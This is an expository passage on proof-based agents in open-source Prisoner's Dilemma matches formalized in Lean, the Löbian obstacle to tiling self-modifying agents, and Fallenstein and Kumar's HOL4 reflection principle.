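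How large k has to be depends on the opponent. Every proof in S is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so DIMCID(k) can't find a proof about an opponent whose code takes more than k symbols to name, and it cooperates with that opponent. DIMCID is equivalent to DefectBot only in the sense that, for each opponent, it defects once k is large enough.

Problem 6 follows immediately. For large k, DIMCID defects against DupocBot, so by soundness DupocBot's search finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates with it, and DupocBot defects too.

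This refutation did not need a proof assistant. It takes five lines and uses the bounded Löb theorem, which Critch and colleagues used a few paragraphs after the example to prove that DIMCID defects against itself and against CupodBot. The Lean proof removes one small doubt, because the printed argument applies Löb's theorem to p instead of p ∨ q and treats a proof of p as a proof of p ∨ q of the same length, although a proof of p ∨ q needs a few more symbols. The version above avoids this problem, and Lean's kernel would not have accepted the step without a repair.

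Duclaux and colleagues do not report how they found the error. In a general statement, they say they used AI to check mathematical arguments and help with the Lean code, but not to propose hypotheses. The statement does not single out this result, so it is unclear whether the mistake was found through the formalization or by someone reading the proof.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. A natural argument is that CupodBot's code is DupocBot's with C and D exchanged, so the two should take opposite actions, and DupocBot would have to be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. They noted that this argument fails in general because exchanging the letters in the two programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker that both call. A proof system might have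 a short proof that some program plays C but only a longer proof that the same program with the letters exchanged plays D.

S rules this out by design, since exchanging c_C and c_D in a proof gives another proof of the same length. That alone is not enough, because sentences about programs must also name them. The usual way is to use a program's code number, which doesn't change when the constants are exchanged. The sentence "DupocBot plays C" would then become "DupocBot plays D", which is still about DupocBot, the wrong program.

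Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by a recipe. The recipe starts from the smaller of the program's code number and its mirror image's, and has two slots that fix which action constant goes where. Swapping c_C and c_D in DupocBot's name gives CupodBot's name. They name formulas inside a box the same way, which is why "names of programs" and "names of formulas" are among the ten definitions a reader has to check.

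With these names, the two agents search for mirror-image statements:

- DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it.
- CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that DupocBot(k) defects against it.

Either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, S would have proved that DupocBot defects, but DupocBot would cooperate, which contradicts the soundness of S. So both fail, and each agent takes its default action. For every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

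Both agents thus miss something true. CupodBot does cooperate, and DupocBot does defect, but neither fact has a proof of at most k symbols.

The theorem settles Problem 3 for S when the agents have equal limits. In a system that codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, as a programmer might, exchanging the actions does not preserve proofs, so one agent's search could succeed while the other's fails. Both agents would cooperate if only DupocBot's search succeeded, and both would defect if only CupodBot's did. Either outcome would require a proof, at most k symbols long, that one agent's search for proofs of at most k symbols fails. The conjecture therefore also holds in any system without such proofs, symmetric or not, but nobody has shown that the usual systems have none.

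Unequal limits can change the outcome even in S. If m takes more than n symbols to write, CupodBot(n) cannot find a proof about DupocBot(m), just as in a match between two DupocBots. CupodBot(n) therefore cooperates. S can prove the general fact that a limited search cannot find proofs about agents whose names are too long, and a large enough m lets DupocBot(m) find that proof and cooperate too.

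### The matrix of outcomes

The twelve programs in the Lean matrix include CooperateBot, DefectBot and four of the agents in the table at the start of this section (all but DIMCID). Four more run their opponent instead of searching for proofs:

- TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
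- EBot defects against anyone who cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with the others if they cooperate with CooperateBot or, failing that, with a program that mirrors its opponent.

The last two are "trolls". CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, and DupocTrollBot does the same with DupocBot's code.

Lean has a theorem for each of the 78 pairs. In 69 cases the theorem gives the outcome, either for every k or for every large enough k, with both programs using the same k. In the other nine it gives the outcome in terms of an unanswered question about proof lengths. These are the results for the programs that don't run their opponents or single out one by name, with the row player's action first and a question mark for an undecided pair:

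| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC | DIMDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | CC | CD | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| **DefectBot** | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| **DupocBot** | CC | DD | CC | DC | CC | ? |
| **CupodBot** | CC | DD | CD | DD | ? | DD |
| **CIMCIC** | CC | DD | CC | ? | CC | DC |
| **DIMDID** | CC | DD | ? | DD | CD | DD |

Under the symmetry of S, CooperateBot and DefectBot are mirror images, as are DupocBot and CupodBot, and CIMCIC and DIMDID. Replacing every program in a match with its mirror image swaps C and D in the outcome. For example, DupocBot and CIMCIC cooperate with each other, so CupodBot and DIMDID defect against each other. The two undecided pairs in this table are also mirror images, so settling one would settle the other.

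Duclaux and colleagues also used the checked outcomes in calculations outside Lean. They took eight of the programs, assigned the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and used an equilibrium solver with exact arithmetic to list the Nash equilibria of the game in which each player chooses a program. They found equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and full defection. They also simulated 1,000 populations in which programs that score above average become more common, and all of them ended in full cooperation.

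The outcomes for two pairs among these eight programs are undecided, and the figures assume one answer for them. With the other answer, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The simulations are relevant to Problem 2, but they cover only one small set of programs and do not give general conditions. Their payoffs come from kernel-checked theorems, but ordinary, unverified code produced the equilibria and the populations.

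### Proving that a search fails

The match between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot shows what is missing in the nine undecided cases. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Since DupocBot is not CupodBot and the proof system is sound, the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will also cooperate if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

S can quickly prove that DupocBot and CupodBot are different programs. But CupodTrollBot cooperates because there is no proof of at most k symbols that they are the same. To infer from their difference that no such proof exists, S would also have to prove that it does not prove falsehoods, at least in proofs of that length. An inconsistent S would prove that DupocBot is CupodBot, along with everything else.

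A successful search doesn't cause this problem. DupocBot's search succeeds against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with DupocBot. S can verify this by describing the proof that the search finds, so DupocBot and TitForTatBot cooperate with each other for all large k.

When a search of k symbols fails, S cannot always prove in k symbols what the searching program then does. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, so S would have proved something false, which is impossible. AntiBot therefore finds no proof and defects. The statement it searched for is true, but every proof of it is longer than k symbols.

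CIMCIC seems less contrived than AntiBot, but against DefectBot it also cooperates if it finds a proof that it defects. This is because DefectBot never cooperates, so "if CIMCIC cooperates, so does DefectBot" is equivalent to "CIMCIC defects". Finding a proof of this would make CIMCIC cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. By soundness, CIMCIC therefore finds no such proof and defects.

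These examples show that a proof of failure can be longer than the search, but not how much longer it is in other cases. For CupodTrollBot, how much longer depends on a classical problem. Let Con_S(n) be the sentence that S has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. S proves Con_S(n) for any particular n, and the problem is to determine how long the shortest proof is.

Suppose that DupocBot finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. S has then proved that a certain false statement has no proof of length k. A contradiction slightly shorter than k would yield such a proof in a few more lines, so S can conclude, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction of about k symbols. Lean has checked the precise result, which is that S would prove Con_S(k − O(log k)) in k + O((log k)²) symbols.

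No one knows whether it can. Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pavel Pudlák in 1986 proved that for some ε > 0 the proof has at least n^ε symbols. If ε were 1/2, the bound for n = 10^12 would be only a million symbols. In 1987 Pudlák published sharper bounds for suitable theories with finitely many axioms. In those theories, the shortest proof has at least about n/(log n)² symbols and at most a constant multiple of n. These bounds do not transfer directly to S, which has infinitely many axioms and its own way of counting symbols. Even if they did, they would not decide the matches, because the lower bound is below n and the upper bound helps only if its constant is close to 1. At this level of precision, the answer may well depend on how a system writes its proofs.

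The nine undecided pairs come out as follows, with the first-named program's action first:

| Pair | If no short enough proof exists | If one exists |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot with DBot, EBot or CupodTrollBot | D, C | C, C |
| CIMCIC with DBot, EBot, CupodTrollBot or DupocTrollBot | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot with CIMCIC | C, D | C, C or D, D |
| DupocBot with DIMDID | D, C | D, D or C, C |

In seven of these pairs the opponent cooperates either way, so the outcome depends only on whether DupocBot or CIMCIC can prove it. CupodBot against CIMCIC is Problem 5. If CIMCIC can prove within k symbols that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate. If it can't, but CupodBot can prove within k symbols that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither proof exists, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. The 2022 paper had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes. The new theorem gives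 an exact condition for each and shows that finding either proof would also give a short proof of consistency, but it doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

If S has no such short consistency proofs, the middle column holds throughout for large k. The reverse does not follow, because a short proof of Con_S(n) might exist while the proof that DupocBot needs might still be slightly too long. Duclaux and colleagues use the middle column in their main calculations, but they label it a convention, and none of their theorems assumes it. Lean has checked the pair of implications in these nine cases, and they hold unconditionally.

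Any selection of nine of these twelve programs that includes DupocBot contains at least two undecided pairs. If the nine programs in the workshop library are such a selection, then some of their 45 outcome theorems must be conditional too, or depend on a system that differs from S.

### A bounded PrudentBot

The same difficulty determines how far Problem 9 has been solved. Duclaux and colleagues define PrudentBot(k) as the agent that cooperates if it finds proofs, of at most k symbols each, that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. They answer the question "by construction", showing that the agent exists and giving its results against fourteen programs, in addition to the 78 pairs. Eight of these results are settled for all large k. For example, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, as it should.

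The results that make PrudentBot interesting are not among the eight:

| Opponent | If no short enough proof exists | If one exists |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |
| DupocBot | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| EBot | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot | D, C | D, D |
| DIMDID | D, C | D, D |

To cooperate with DupocBot, PrudentBot must first prove within k symbols that DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails, which again requires a short proof of consistency. The same obstacle arises when PrudentBot plays its own copy. So it is unknown whether this agent ever cooperates with DupocBot or with itself. PrudentBot was invented to do both, and to exploit CooperateBot, so Problem 9 is at best partly answered.

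The unbounded theory suggests that the problem is the choice of proof system. The bounded agent in Lean runs both searches in S, so it corresponds to PB′, the variant of PrudentBot that runs its check in PA instead of PA+1. If S has no short consistency proofs, the bounded agent defects against DupocBot just as PB′ defects against FairBot.

Duclaux and colleagues write that agents with limited searches cannot move to a stronger system, only to a larger limit. This is true in their framework, where every search uses S, but one could define an agent that runs its check against DefectBot in S plus the axiom that S is consistent, and its other searches in S. A single proof in the stronger system shows that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot for every k, so the check would succeed for all large k. S could verify that the check succeeds, and the bounded Löb theorem should then give cooperation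 with DupocBot and between two copies of the agent. The agent would remain unexploitable, as the unbounded PrudentBot does when its check runs in a stronger system. This argument is a sketch, not a checked theorem, but the library already covers most of what a Lean proof would need, including the bounded Löb theorem and the resources needed to verify proofs.

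## The Löbian obstacle and tiling agents

A PrudentBot that runs its check against DefectBot in a stronger system relies on an axiom that the weaker system is consistent. Agents that build other agents need a similar axiom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the GL solver, explained why in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They asked what could justify a program replacing itself with an improved version that might later do the same.

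An agent *tiles* if it approves successors built on its own decision rule, generation after generation. According to LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents*, an agent that reasons by proof can trust such successors if it can prove that all their conclusions will be true. The *Löbian obstacle* is its inability to prove this.

### The argument

Suppose an agent A₁ manages a reservoir. Its goal G is the sentence "the reservoir never overflows". It reasons in a theory T that extends PA, and it takes an action only if T proves that taking the action implies G. One of its options is to hand control to A₀, a faster program with the same goal, theory and rule. A₀ can open the gate or keep it shut. Let b be the sentence that A₀ takes a particular one of these two actions.

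1. A₁ hands over only if T proves that G then holds.
2. A₀ will either open the gate or keep it shut, so it is enough for T to prove b → G for each action.
3. From A₀'s code, T proves b → □(b → G), because A₀ acts only on a proof.
4. A₁ does not know which action A₀ will choose or what its proof will be. To get from line 3 to b → G, it needs the principle □(b → G) → (b → G) for each action.
5. If T proves this principle for an action, then by Löb's theorem T already proves b → G for that action.
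6. If T proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ, it does so for 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem T then proves 0 = 1, and with it everything else.

Line 5 is already a problem, because T would prove that the reservoir never overflows, whatever the weather, both if A₀ opens the gate and if A₀ keeps it shut. A₀ reasons in T too, so it would have a proof in favor of either action, and its rule would no longer exclude either one. If A₀ then keeps the gate shut during a flood, T has proved something false.

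### Logic and assumptions about agents

Line 5 is Löb's theorem, and line 6 follows directly from it. Both apply to any theory that meets the theorem's conditions, whether or not an agent uses it. Lines 1 to 4 describe a particular kind of agent, and each contains an assumption that one could drop. For example, line 2 assumes that A₀ will always find a proof in favor of one of its actions, which A₁ would also have to prove.

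All the claims about A₀ also assume H, that the handover takes place. The argument still works if T can verify H by a finite computation, because H then implies □H. From □(H → φ) and H, T derives □φ, and then φ by the principle in line 4. So T proves □(H → φ) → (H → φ), and by Löb's theorem it proves H → φ.

The obstacle arises when A₁ must approve A₀'s conclusions in advance, so the argument doesn't show that A₁ can never build a successor. A₁ can hand over to A₀ if it can work out for itself that A₀ will open the gate and that opening it is safe. It can also act on any finished proof that A₀ sends back, because it can check that proof line by line.

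It also matters that A₁ recognizes A₀'s theory as its own. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a related result from epistemology, that an idealized truthful machine that can do arithmetic and reflect on itself cannot know both that it is truthful and what its code is. Reinhardt conjectured, and Carlson proved, that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which. This helps A₁ little, because A₁ has to read A₀'s code before approving it.

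### A series of weaker and weaker theories

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory T cannot prove every sentence of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", but a stronger theory can. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ together with every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds the corresponding sentences about T₁, and so on. If PA is sound, all these theories are too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider a sequence of agents that use these theories, where each agent builds a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own.

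With three generations it works like this:

| Agent | Reasons in | Can approve successors that reason in |
|---|---|---|
| A₂ | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
| A₁ | T₁ | T₀ |
| A₀ | T₀ | no theory in the series |

A₂ can approve A₁ because T₂ contains the sentence "if T₁ proves b → G, then b → G" for every action b that A₁ might take. One such action is building A₀, which A₁ does only after proving in T₁ that G will then hold. A₂ accepts any such proof, so it does not have to examine A₀ itself. A₁ approves A₀ in the same way.

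A₀ can still open and close the gate. But it cannot approve another agent that acts on proofs in PA, because PA cannot prove its own soundness, so no further handover is possible. Starting from T₁₀₀ allows a hundred handovers instead of two. Infinite indices don't remove the limit either. An agent that reasons in the combination of all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can choose a successor with as large an index as it likes, but after that choice only finitely many handovers remain.

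A₀'s mathematical theory is weaker than A₂'s, but A₀ may be better in every other way, with faster hardware and more knowledge of dams. Most decisions about a reservoir would never need the axioms A₀ lacks. This is still an odd kind of self-improvement, because every generation has to give up axioms that its parent relied on, and the designers must decide at the start how many generations there can be.

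### Series that never end

MIRI researchers also found an endless series of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. One can build such a series from ZF, the standard theory of sets. Suppose that ZF were inconsistent, and let c be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in it. For each n, let Uₙ be PA with one added axiom:

*If c exists and is greater than n, then PA+(c − n) is consistent.*

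PA+m is the system from PrudentBot's definition, with m layers of consistency axioms. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, there is no such c and all these axioms are true. Uₙ can still prove that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases.

- *c does not exist.* If Uₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, PA would refute its added axiom, and would therefore prove that some PA+m is inconsistent. ZF proves everything that PA proves, but it also proves that every PA+m is consistent. ZF would then be inconsistent, and c would exist after all.
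- *c exists.* Uₙ can check directly that no number up to n + 1 codes a contradiction in ZF, so c is greater than n + 1. PA can verify the value of c, which makes Uₙ₊₁ equivalent to PA+(c − n). The added axiom of Uₙ states that this system is consistent.

Consistency is enough for a goal of the form "this never happens", for the same reason that it protects FairBot against a program that halts. If an overflow were going to happen, Uₙ₊₁ could prove it by checking it step by step, so a consistent Uₙ₊₁ could not also prove that no overflow will ever happen. An agent that reasons in Uₙ can use this argument to approve a successor that reasons in Uₙ₊₁, and the sequence of successors can continue indefinitely.

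Each theory is still strictly weaker than the one before, although none falls below PA. The agents also can't prove in general that the line will continue, because they would have to rule out a contradiction in ZF at every number, not just up to n + 1. It is also strange that a reservoir controller's confidence in its successor depends on whether ZF contains a contradiction.

*Parametric polymorphism*, an idea of Benja Fallenstein's that the 2013 paper develops, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a constant κ (kappa) to the language of PA without fixing which number κ stands for. The theory T_κ has the following axiom for every formula φ(x):

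*If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

Suppose a new agent takes charge of the reservoir each day, and the agent on day t acts only if T_κ proves there will be no overflow from day t through day t + κ. Its successor needs a proof that covers day t + 1 through day t + 1 + κ. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the agent on day t accept the successor's conclusion with κ − 1 in place of κ, which covers day t + 1 through day t + κ. The agent then checks day t separately, which completes the proof it needs. If κ = 0, it only has to check day t.

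The theorems of T_κ are true for every value of κ, by induction. When κ is 0, the added axioms are vacuously true. When κ is n + 1, they mean only that whatever T_κ proves about κ holds for n, which is true if the theorems are true when κ is n. Löb's theorem doesn't make T_κ inconsistent, because these axioms are weaker than □φ → φ.

Because the proofs cover κ days for every possible κ, an outsider can conclude that the reservoir never overflows, but the agent itself can't. If its goal were "never overflows" instead of "doesn't overflow for κ days", it would have no guarantee about its successor when κ is 0, and the argument would fail. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe their technical methods as only a partial answer to the underlying puzzle.

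### The procrastination paradox

The endless series Uₙ provides only a limited kind of trust. Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* shows why agents should not use an endless series in which each theory proves that the next is right about everything.

A line of agents, one for each day, has the goal that somebody eventually presses a button, no matter when. The agent on day n reasons in a theory Vₙ that proves "if Vₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

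1. In Vₙ, consider the agent on day n + 1. Either it presses the button, or Vₙ₊₁ proves that someone after day n + 1 does.
2. In the second case, Vₙ concludes that someone after day n + 1 does press it, because it vouches for Vₙ₊₁.
3. In both cases someone presses the button after day n. Vₙ has now proved this, so the agent on day n leaves the button alone.
4. The same is true for every n, so nobody ever presses the button.

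Each agent has a valid proof that the button will be pressed, but it never is. The theories in an infinite sequence therefore cannot all be sound if each trusts its successors this much. They might still be consistent, but they would then describe a world in which someone presses the button after a "number" of days larger than every ordinary number.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Tiling Agents* asks the general question of when an agent's proof that an action leads to its goal means that the goal is actually achieved. Proof-based agents are supposed to be safe because proofs are reliable, but these agents lose that advantage by trusting their successors too much.

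The constructions above avoid the paradox in different ways. In the finite series, the last agent has nobody to leave the button to, so it presses the button itself. The theories Uₙ prove one another sound only for claims that something never happens, and "someone eventually presses the button" is not such a claim. An agent that uses T_κ would have the goal that someone presses the button within κ days. Since κ might be 0, the agent has to press the button today, even if waiting until tomorrow would do no harm. A deadline, or a goal that loses value with time, also helps, because the agents then lose something by waiting.

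### What has been machine-checked

Once Löb's theorem has been machine-checked, proving the logical core of the obstacle takes only a few more lines. The Lean library *Foundation* includes the theorem for PA. It follows that no consistent extension of PA covered by the library can prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" for every sentence φ, as setting φ to 0 = 1 shows. The Isabelle proof gives the same result for HF, the theory of finite sets.

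As of December 2026, a search had found no Lean formalization of the agent model, the finite series, the endless series or parametric polymorphism. The search did not cover Isabelle, Rocq, Agda or HOL4, except for a later proposal, model polymorphism, which has a HOL4 implementation. Berns's Lean library might contain a statement of the Löbian obstacle. The other two Lean libraries from 2026, one by Duclaux and colleagues and one from *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, are about matches between programs.

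The closest Lean work found is the project that accompanies *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). Its proofs are complete and add no axioms, but they do not yet cover every statement in the paper. The results it lists as checked are about how agents change state, what resources they can use and how many questions a learner must ask. None is about an agent that approves a successor by proof.

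The theories would probably be the easy part to formalize. The finite series needs a recursive definition. T_κ is harder to define because its axioms refer to provability in T_κ itself, which requires the diagonal lemma. The proof that T_κ's theorems are true is then a short induction. For the endless series, any theory that extends PA and proves every PA+m consistent could replace ZF.

The agents need more new definitions:

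| Definition | What it has to specify |
|---|---|
| World | how the state of the reservoir on each day follows from the programs in charge and their actions |
| Action | what a program can do, including starting another program |
| Goal | which sentence about the states stands for G |
| Decision rule | that a program takes an action only if T proves that G holds if it does |
| Default | what a program does when it finds no proof |
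| Tiling | that every program in the line follows the rule and can approve the next |

Duclaux and colleagues already have program codes and a formal account of what a program does when it runs, and someone could adapt both for several of these.

The hardest premise to state is that A₁ cannot predict what A₀ will do. If A₀ finds a proof and opens the gate, its run is a finite computation, so T proves that A₀ opens the gate. With unlimited proof search, A₁ could find both that proof and the one A₀ found, and would never have to trust A₀'s reasoning in general. The statement "T cannot prove which action A₀ takes" is therefore false for a successor that finishes its search.

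The informal argument means either that working out A₀'s choice would take A₁ too much computation, or that A₀ will receive information that A₁ doesn't have yet. The first requires limits on proof length, as in the theory of DupocBot. The second requires one proof that covers every observation A₀ might make. These would be different theorems, and the 2013 argument does not by itself determine which one to formalize.

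### Is the obstacle a product of the model?

Some critics think the obstacle comes from requiring a proof that agents don't need. They argue that anyone who uses a logic already believes, outside the logic, that its proofs lead to true conclusions, and that people rely on such beliefs every day without proving them. On this view, A₁ should extend its confidence in its own proofs to those of A₀. Since T doesn't have to prove anything about itself, Löb's theorem does not apply.

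An outside belief that T is sound can help only if it changes what A₁ does. If A₁'s rule still demands a proof in T, A₁ still refuses to hand over. If the belief does change A₁'s behavior, then A₁ in effect reasons in a larger theory, T plus the claim that T is sound. That theory can be sound, but it lets A₁ vouch only for successors that rely on T alone. A successor with the same outside belief as A₁ relies on the larger theory, which A₁ cannot vouch for, so this leads back to the finite series.

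The critics reply that A₀'s other beliefs don't matter if its job is to produce proofs in T. This is true if A₀ is a tool that returns its results to A₁. But a full replacement for A₁ must also decide whether to approve its own successor, which requires the same outside belief A₁ has.

Another suggestion is to change what A₁ has to prove. It could approve any successor that provably takes no action without a proof in T that the action is safe, and that builds no agent without the same restriction. A₁ can verify this by reading the code, without having to infer that what T proves is true. Agents of this kind do tile, but no generation can ever adopt a better theory than T, and A₁ approves its successor because it has the right form, not because of what will happen to the reservoir. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted approval to follow from the same reasoning about consequences that an agent applies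 to everything else. Designers may not mind giving that up if they are satisfied with T or plan to keep a fixed outer layer that the system never replaces.

A further objection compares Löb's theorem with the halting problem. No program can tell for every program whether it halts, but people often prove that particular programs do. Similarly, T may be able to prove that a particular successor is reliable even though it can't prove that all its own theorems are true. This works when the successor's proof search is limited. For any fixed k, PA proves □ₖφ → φ, so an agent that can search long enough proofs can approve a successor that uses the same theory but only searches proofs of up to k symbols.

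Successive agents then run out of room for proofs. For example, if approving a successor with limit k took a proof of k² symbols, an agent with a limit of 10^16 could approve one with a limit of 10^8, which could approve one with 10^4, which could approve one with 100. The actual proof length needed is unknown because it depends on the length of the same consistency proofs that leave nine of the matches between bounded agents undecided.

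More recent work mostly drops the requirement of proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still counts the Löbian obstacle among the formal limits on self-improving systems, but its own construction requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, so no system has to prove itself sound.

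## Vingean reflection proposals and their HOL4 implementation

MIRI tried to turn one answer to the Löbian obstacle into working software. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, who proposed parametric polymorphism, and Ramana Kumar, a theorem-proving specialist at the University of Cambridge, implemented a reflection principle in the proof assistant HOL4. A reflection principle has the form "if φ is provable, then φ", and theirs depends on an assumption about very large sets. They then started writing a program that could replace itself with a provably safe successor. It was unfinished as of the last progress reports found, from 2017.

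### Reasoning about a smarter successor

*Vingean reflection*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that are more intelligent than it is. Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a technical report on the subject, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They start from the *Vingean principle* that an agent can reason about its smarter successors only in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win.

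Fallenstein and Soares argue that formal models of self-improvement should satisfy this principle, and that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not. To calculate the expected utility of building a successor, an expected utility maximizer would have to work out what the successor does in every situation it might face. An agent that uses proofs can reason more abstractly, because it only needs to know that its successor acts on proofs. According to the abstract, real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

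### The suggester–verifier design

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that does not have to trust its own most intelligent part. The agent has a *fallback policy*, which gives a default action for every observation. A *suggester* looks for something better, and a *verifier* checks the suggester's proofs. The agent works as follows:

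1. It makes an observation.
2. The suggester returns an action and a formal proof, in a theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default action.
3. The verifier checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. If it is invalid, or if the suggester returned nothing, the agent takes the default action.

In the reservoir example, the default could be to open the gate halfway whenever the water is high. If the suggester proposes keeping the gate shut, it must prove that this is at least as good. The suggester can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, since a suggestion without a valid proof has no effect. If T proves only true statements, the agent always does at least as well as its default policy, which could be to do nothing. The designers still have to trust the formal definition of expected utility, because it contains the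 agent's whole model of the world. If that model is wrong, the agent could take a disastrous action even with a valid proof.

Amin describes the same division of labor for present-day self-modifying systems. A language model can propose changes together with proofs, and only a small mechanical kernel has to be trusted.

The design closely resembles the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares note that the two are essentially the same if the fallback policy is to keep using the suggester and verifier. The suggester's task is then much harder, because it has to prove how the new action compares with everything the present design might still achieve.

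An agent of this kind may want to install a successor of the same kind. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, lists what T has to prove first:

- The action really does install the successor.
- The successor takes an action other than its default only if it has a proof, in some theory T′, that the action is at least as good.
- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the present one.
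- Whatever T′ proves is true.

Soares shows that the agent can install a new fallback policy even if cosmic rays or something else might make the installation fail, as long as the new policy is still the better choice after the agent accounts for the harm a failure would do.

The Löbian obstacle appears in the last requirement. If T′ is T, then T can meet this requirement only if it already proves that *every* action is at least as good as the new default, which would make that default the worst policy possible.

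One way around this is the infinite series of theories, in which one theory proves another sound only for claims that something never happens. Fallenstein and Soares show how to turn a comparison of expected utilities into such a claim when later rewards count for less.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, the remaining weights add up to 1/1024. One can pick a cutoff for each option, then assume that the new action earns the maximum reward at every step after its cutoff and that the default earns nothing after its own. Comparing the two totals is then a finite calculation. The new action is at least as good as the default exactly when its total is never lower than the default's, whatever the cutoffs.

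### Inner and outer HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) presents a reflection principle for higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of the proof assistants HOL4 and HOL Light. Every expression in HOL has a type, such as number, truth value, or function from numbers to numbers. In the usual interpretation, each type stands for a nonempty set, and each expression stands for an element of its type's set.

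The implementation uses two copies of the logic. *Outer HOL* is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. *Inner HOL* is a formalized copy whose expressions and proofs are data that those theorems describe. For example, `Suc x` is the outer HOL expression for the number after x. Its inner counterpart is a tree representing the constant named "Suc" applied to the variable named "x". A short program can build this tree from the outer expression.

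Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens had already proved in HOL4 that inner HOL is *sound*, meaning that its theorems are true in all its models. A model assigns a set to serve as the inner numbers, a function on that set to serve as the inner "Suc", and so on. These sets all come from a universe of sets, which is a type µ in outer HOL. The soundness theorem therefore establishes facts about sets in µ, but the conclusion of a reflection principle has to be about HOL4's own numbers.

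Fallenstein and Kumar bridge this gap with a function called `to_inner`. For each type, it matches the type's values one to one with the elements of some set in µ. Any such set will do, so they let HOL pick a suitable matching. They also label each element by type, so that values of different types never map to the same element. Truth values and functions are exceptions, because the semantics of HOL fixes which sets represent them.

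Their program then builds a model in which every inner constant stands for the image of its outer counterpart. For example, if `to_inner` sends 3 to an element e₃ and 4 to e₄, the inner "Suc" must send e₃ to e₄. For each outer expression, the program proves a *certificate theorem*, which states that the inner expression's meaning in this model is the image of the outer expression's value. It starts with the constants and variables and works up to the whole expression.

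The argument for the reflection principle is then short:

1. Suppose that inner HOL proves φ.
2. By soundness, the inner φ is true in every model, including the one the program built.
3. By the certificate theorem, the inner φ is true in that model exactly when φ holds in outer HOL.
4. So φ holds.

### The large-cardinal assumption

All this requires µ to be big enough to contain a model of HOL. HOL cannot prove that any type is that big, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that µ is *strongly inaccessible*, a standard notion from set theory with three parts:

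- µ is uncountable.
- Any subset of µ that is smaller than µ has a power set (the set of all its subsets) that is also smaller than µ.
- µ is not a union of fewer than µ sets that are each smaller than µ.

The natural numbers have the last two properties, because a finite set has only finitely many subsets and a finite union of finite sets is finite. A strongly inaccessible set also can't be reached from smaller sets in these ways, but unlike the natural numbers, it is uncountable.

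A HOL4 theorem shows that a strongly inaccessible µ supplies all the set theory that the soundness proof needs. The assumption is stronger than necessary, but set theorists know it well, and the earlier work had assumed a custom list of set-theoretic axioms instead. The principle also requires µ to be larger than `ind`, HOL's basic infinite type. With □φ now meaning that inner HOL proves φ, the result for a sentence φ is:

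*If µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than `ind`, then □φ → φ.*

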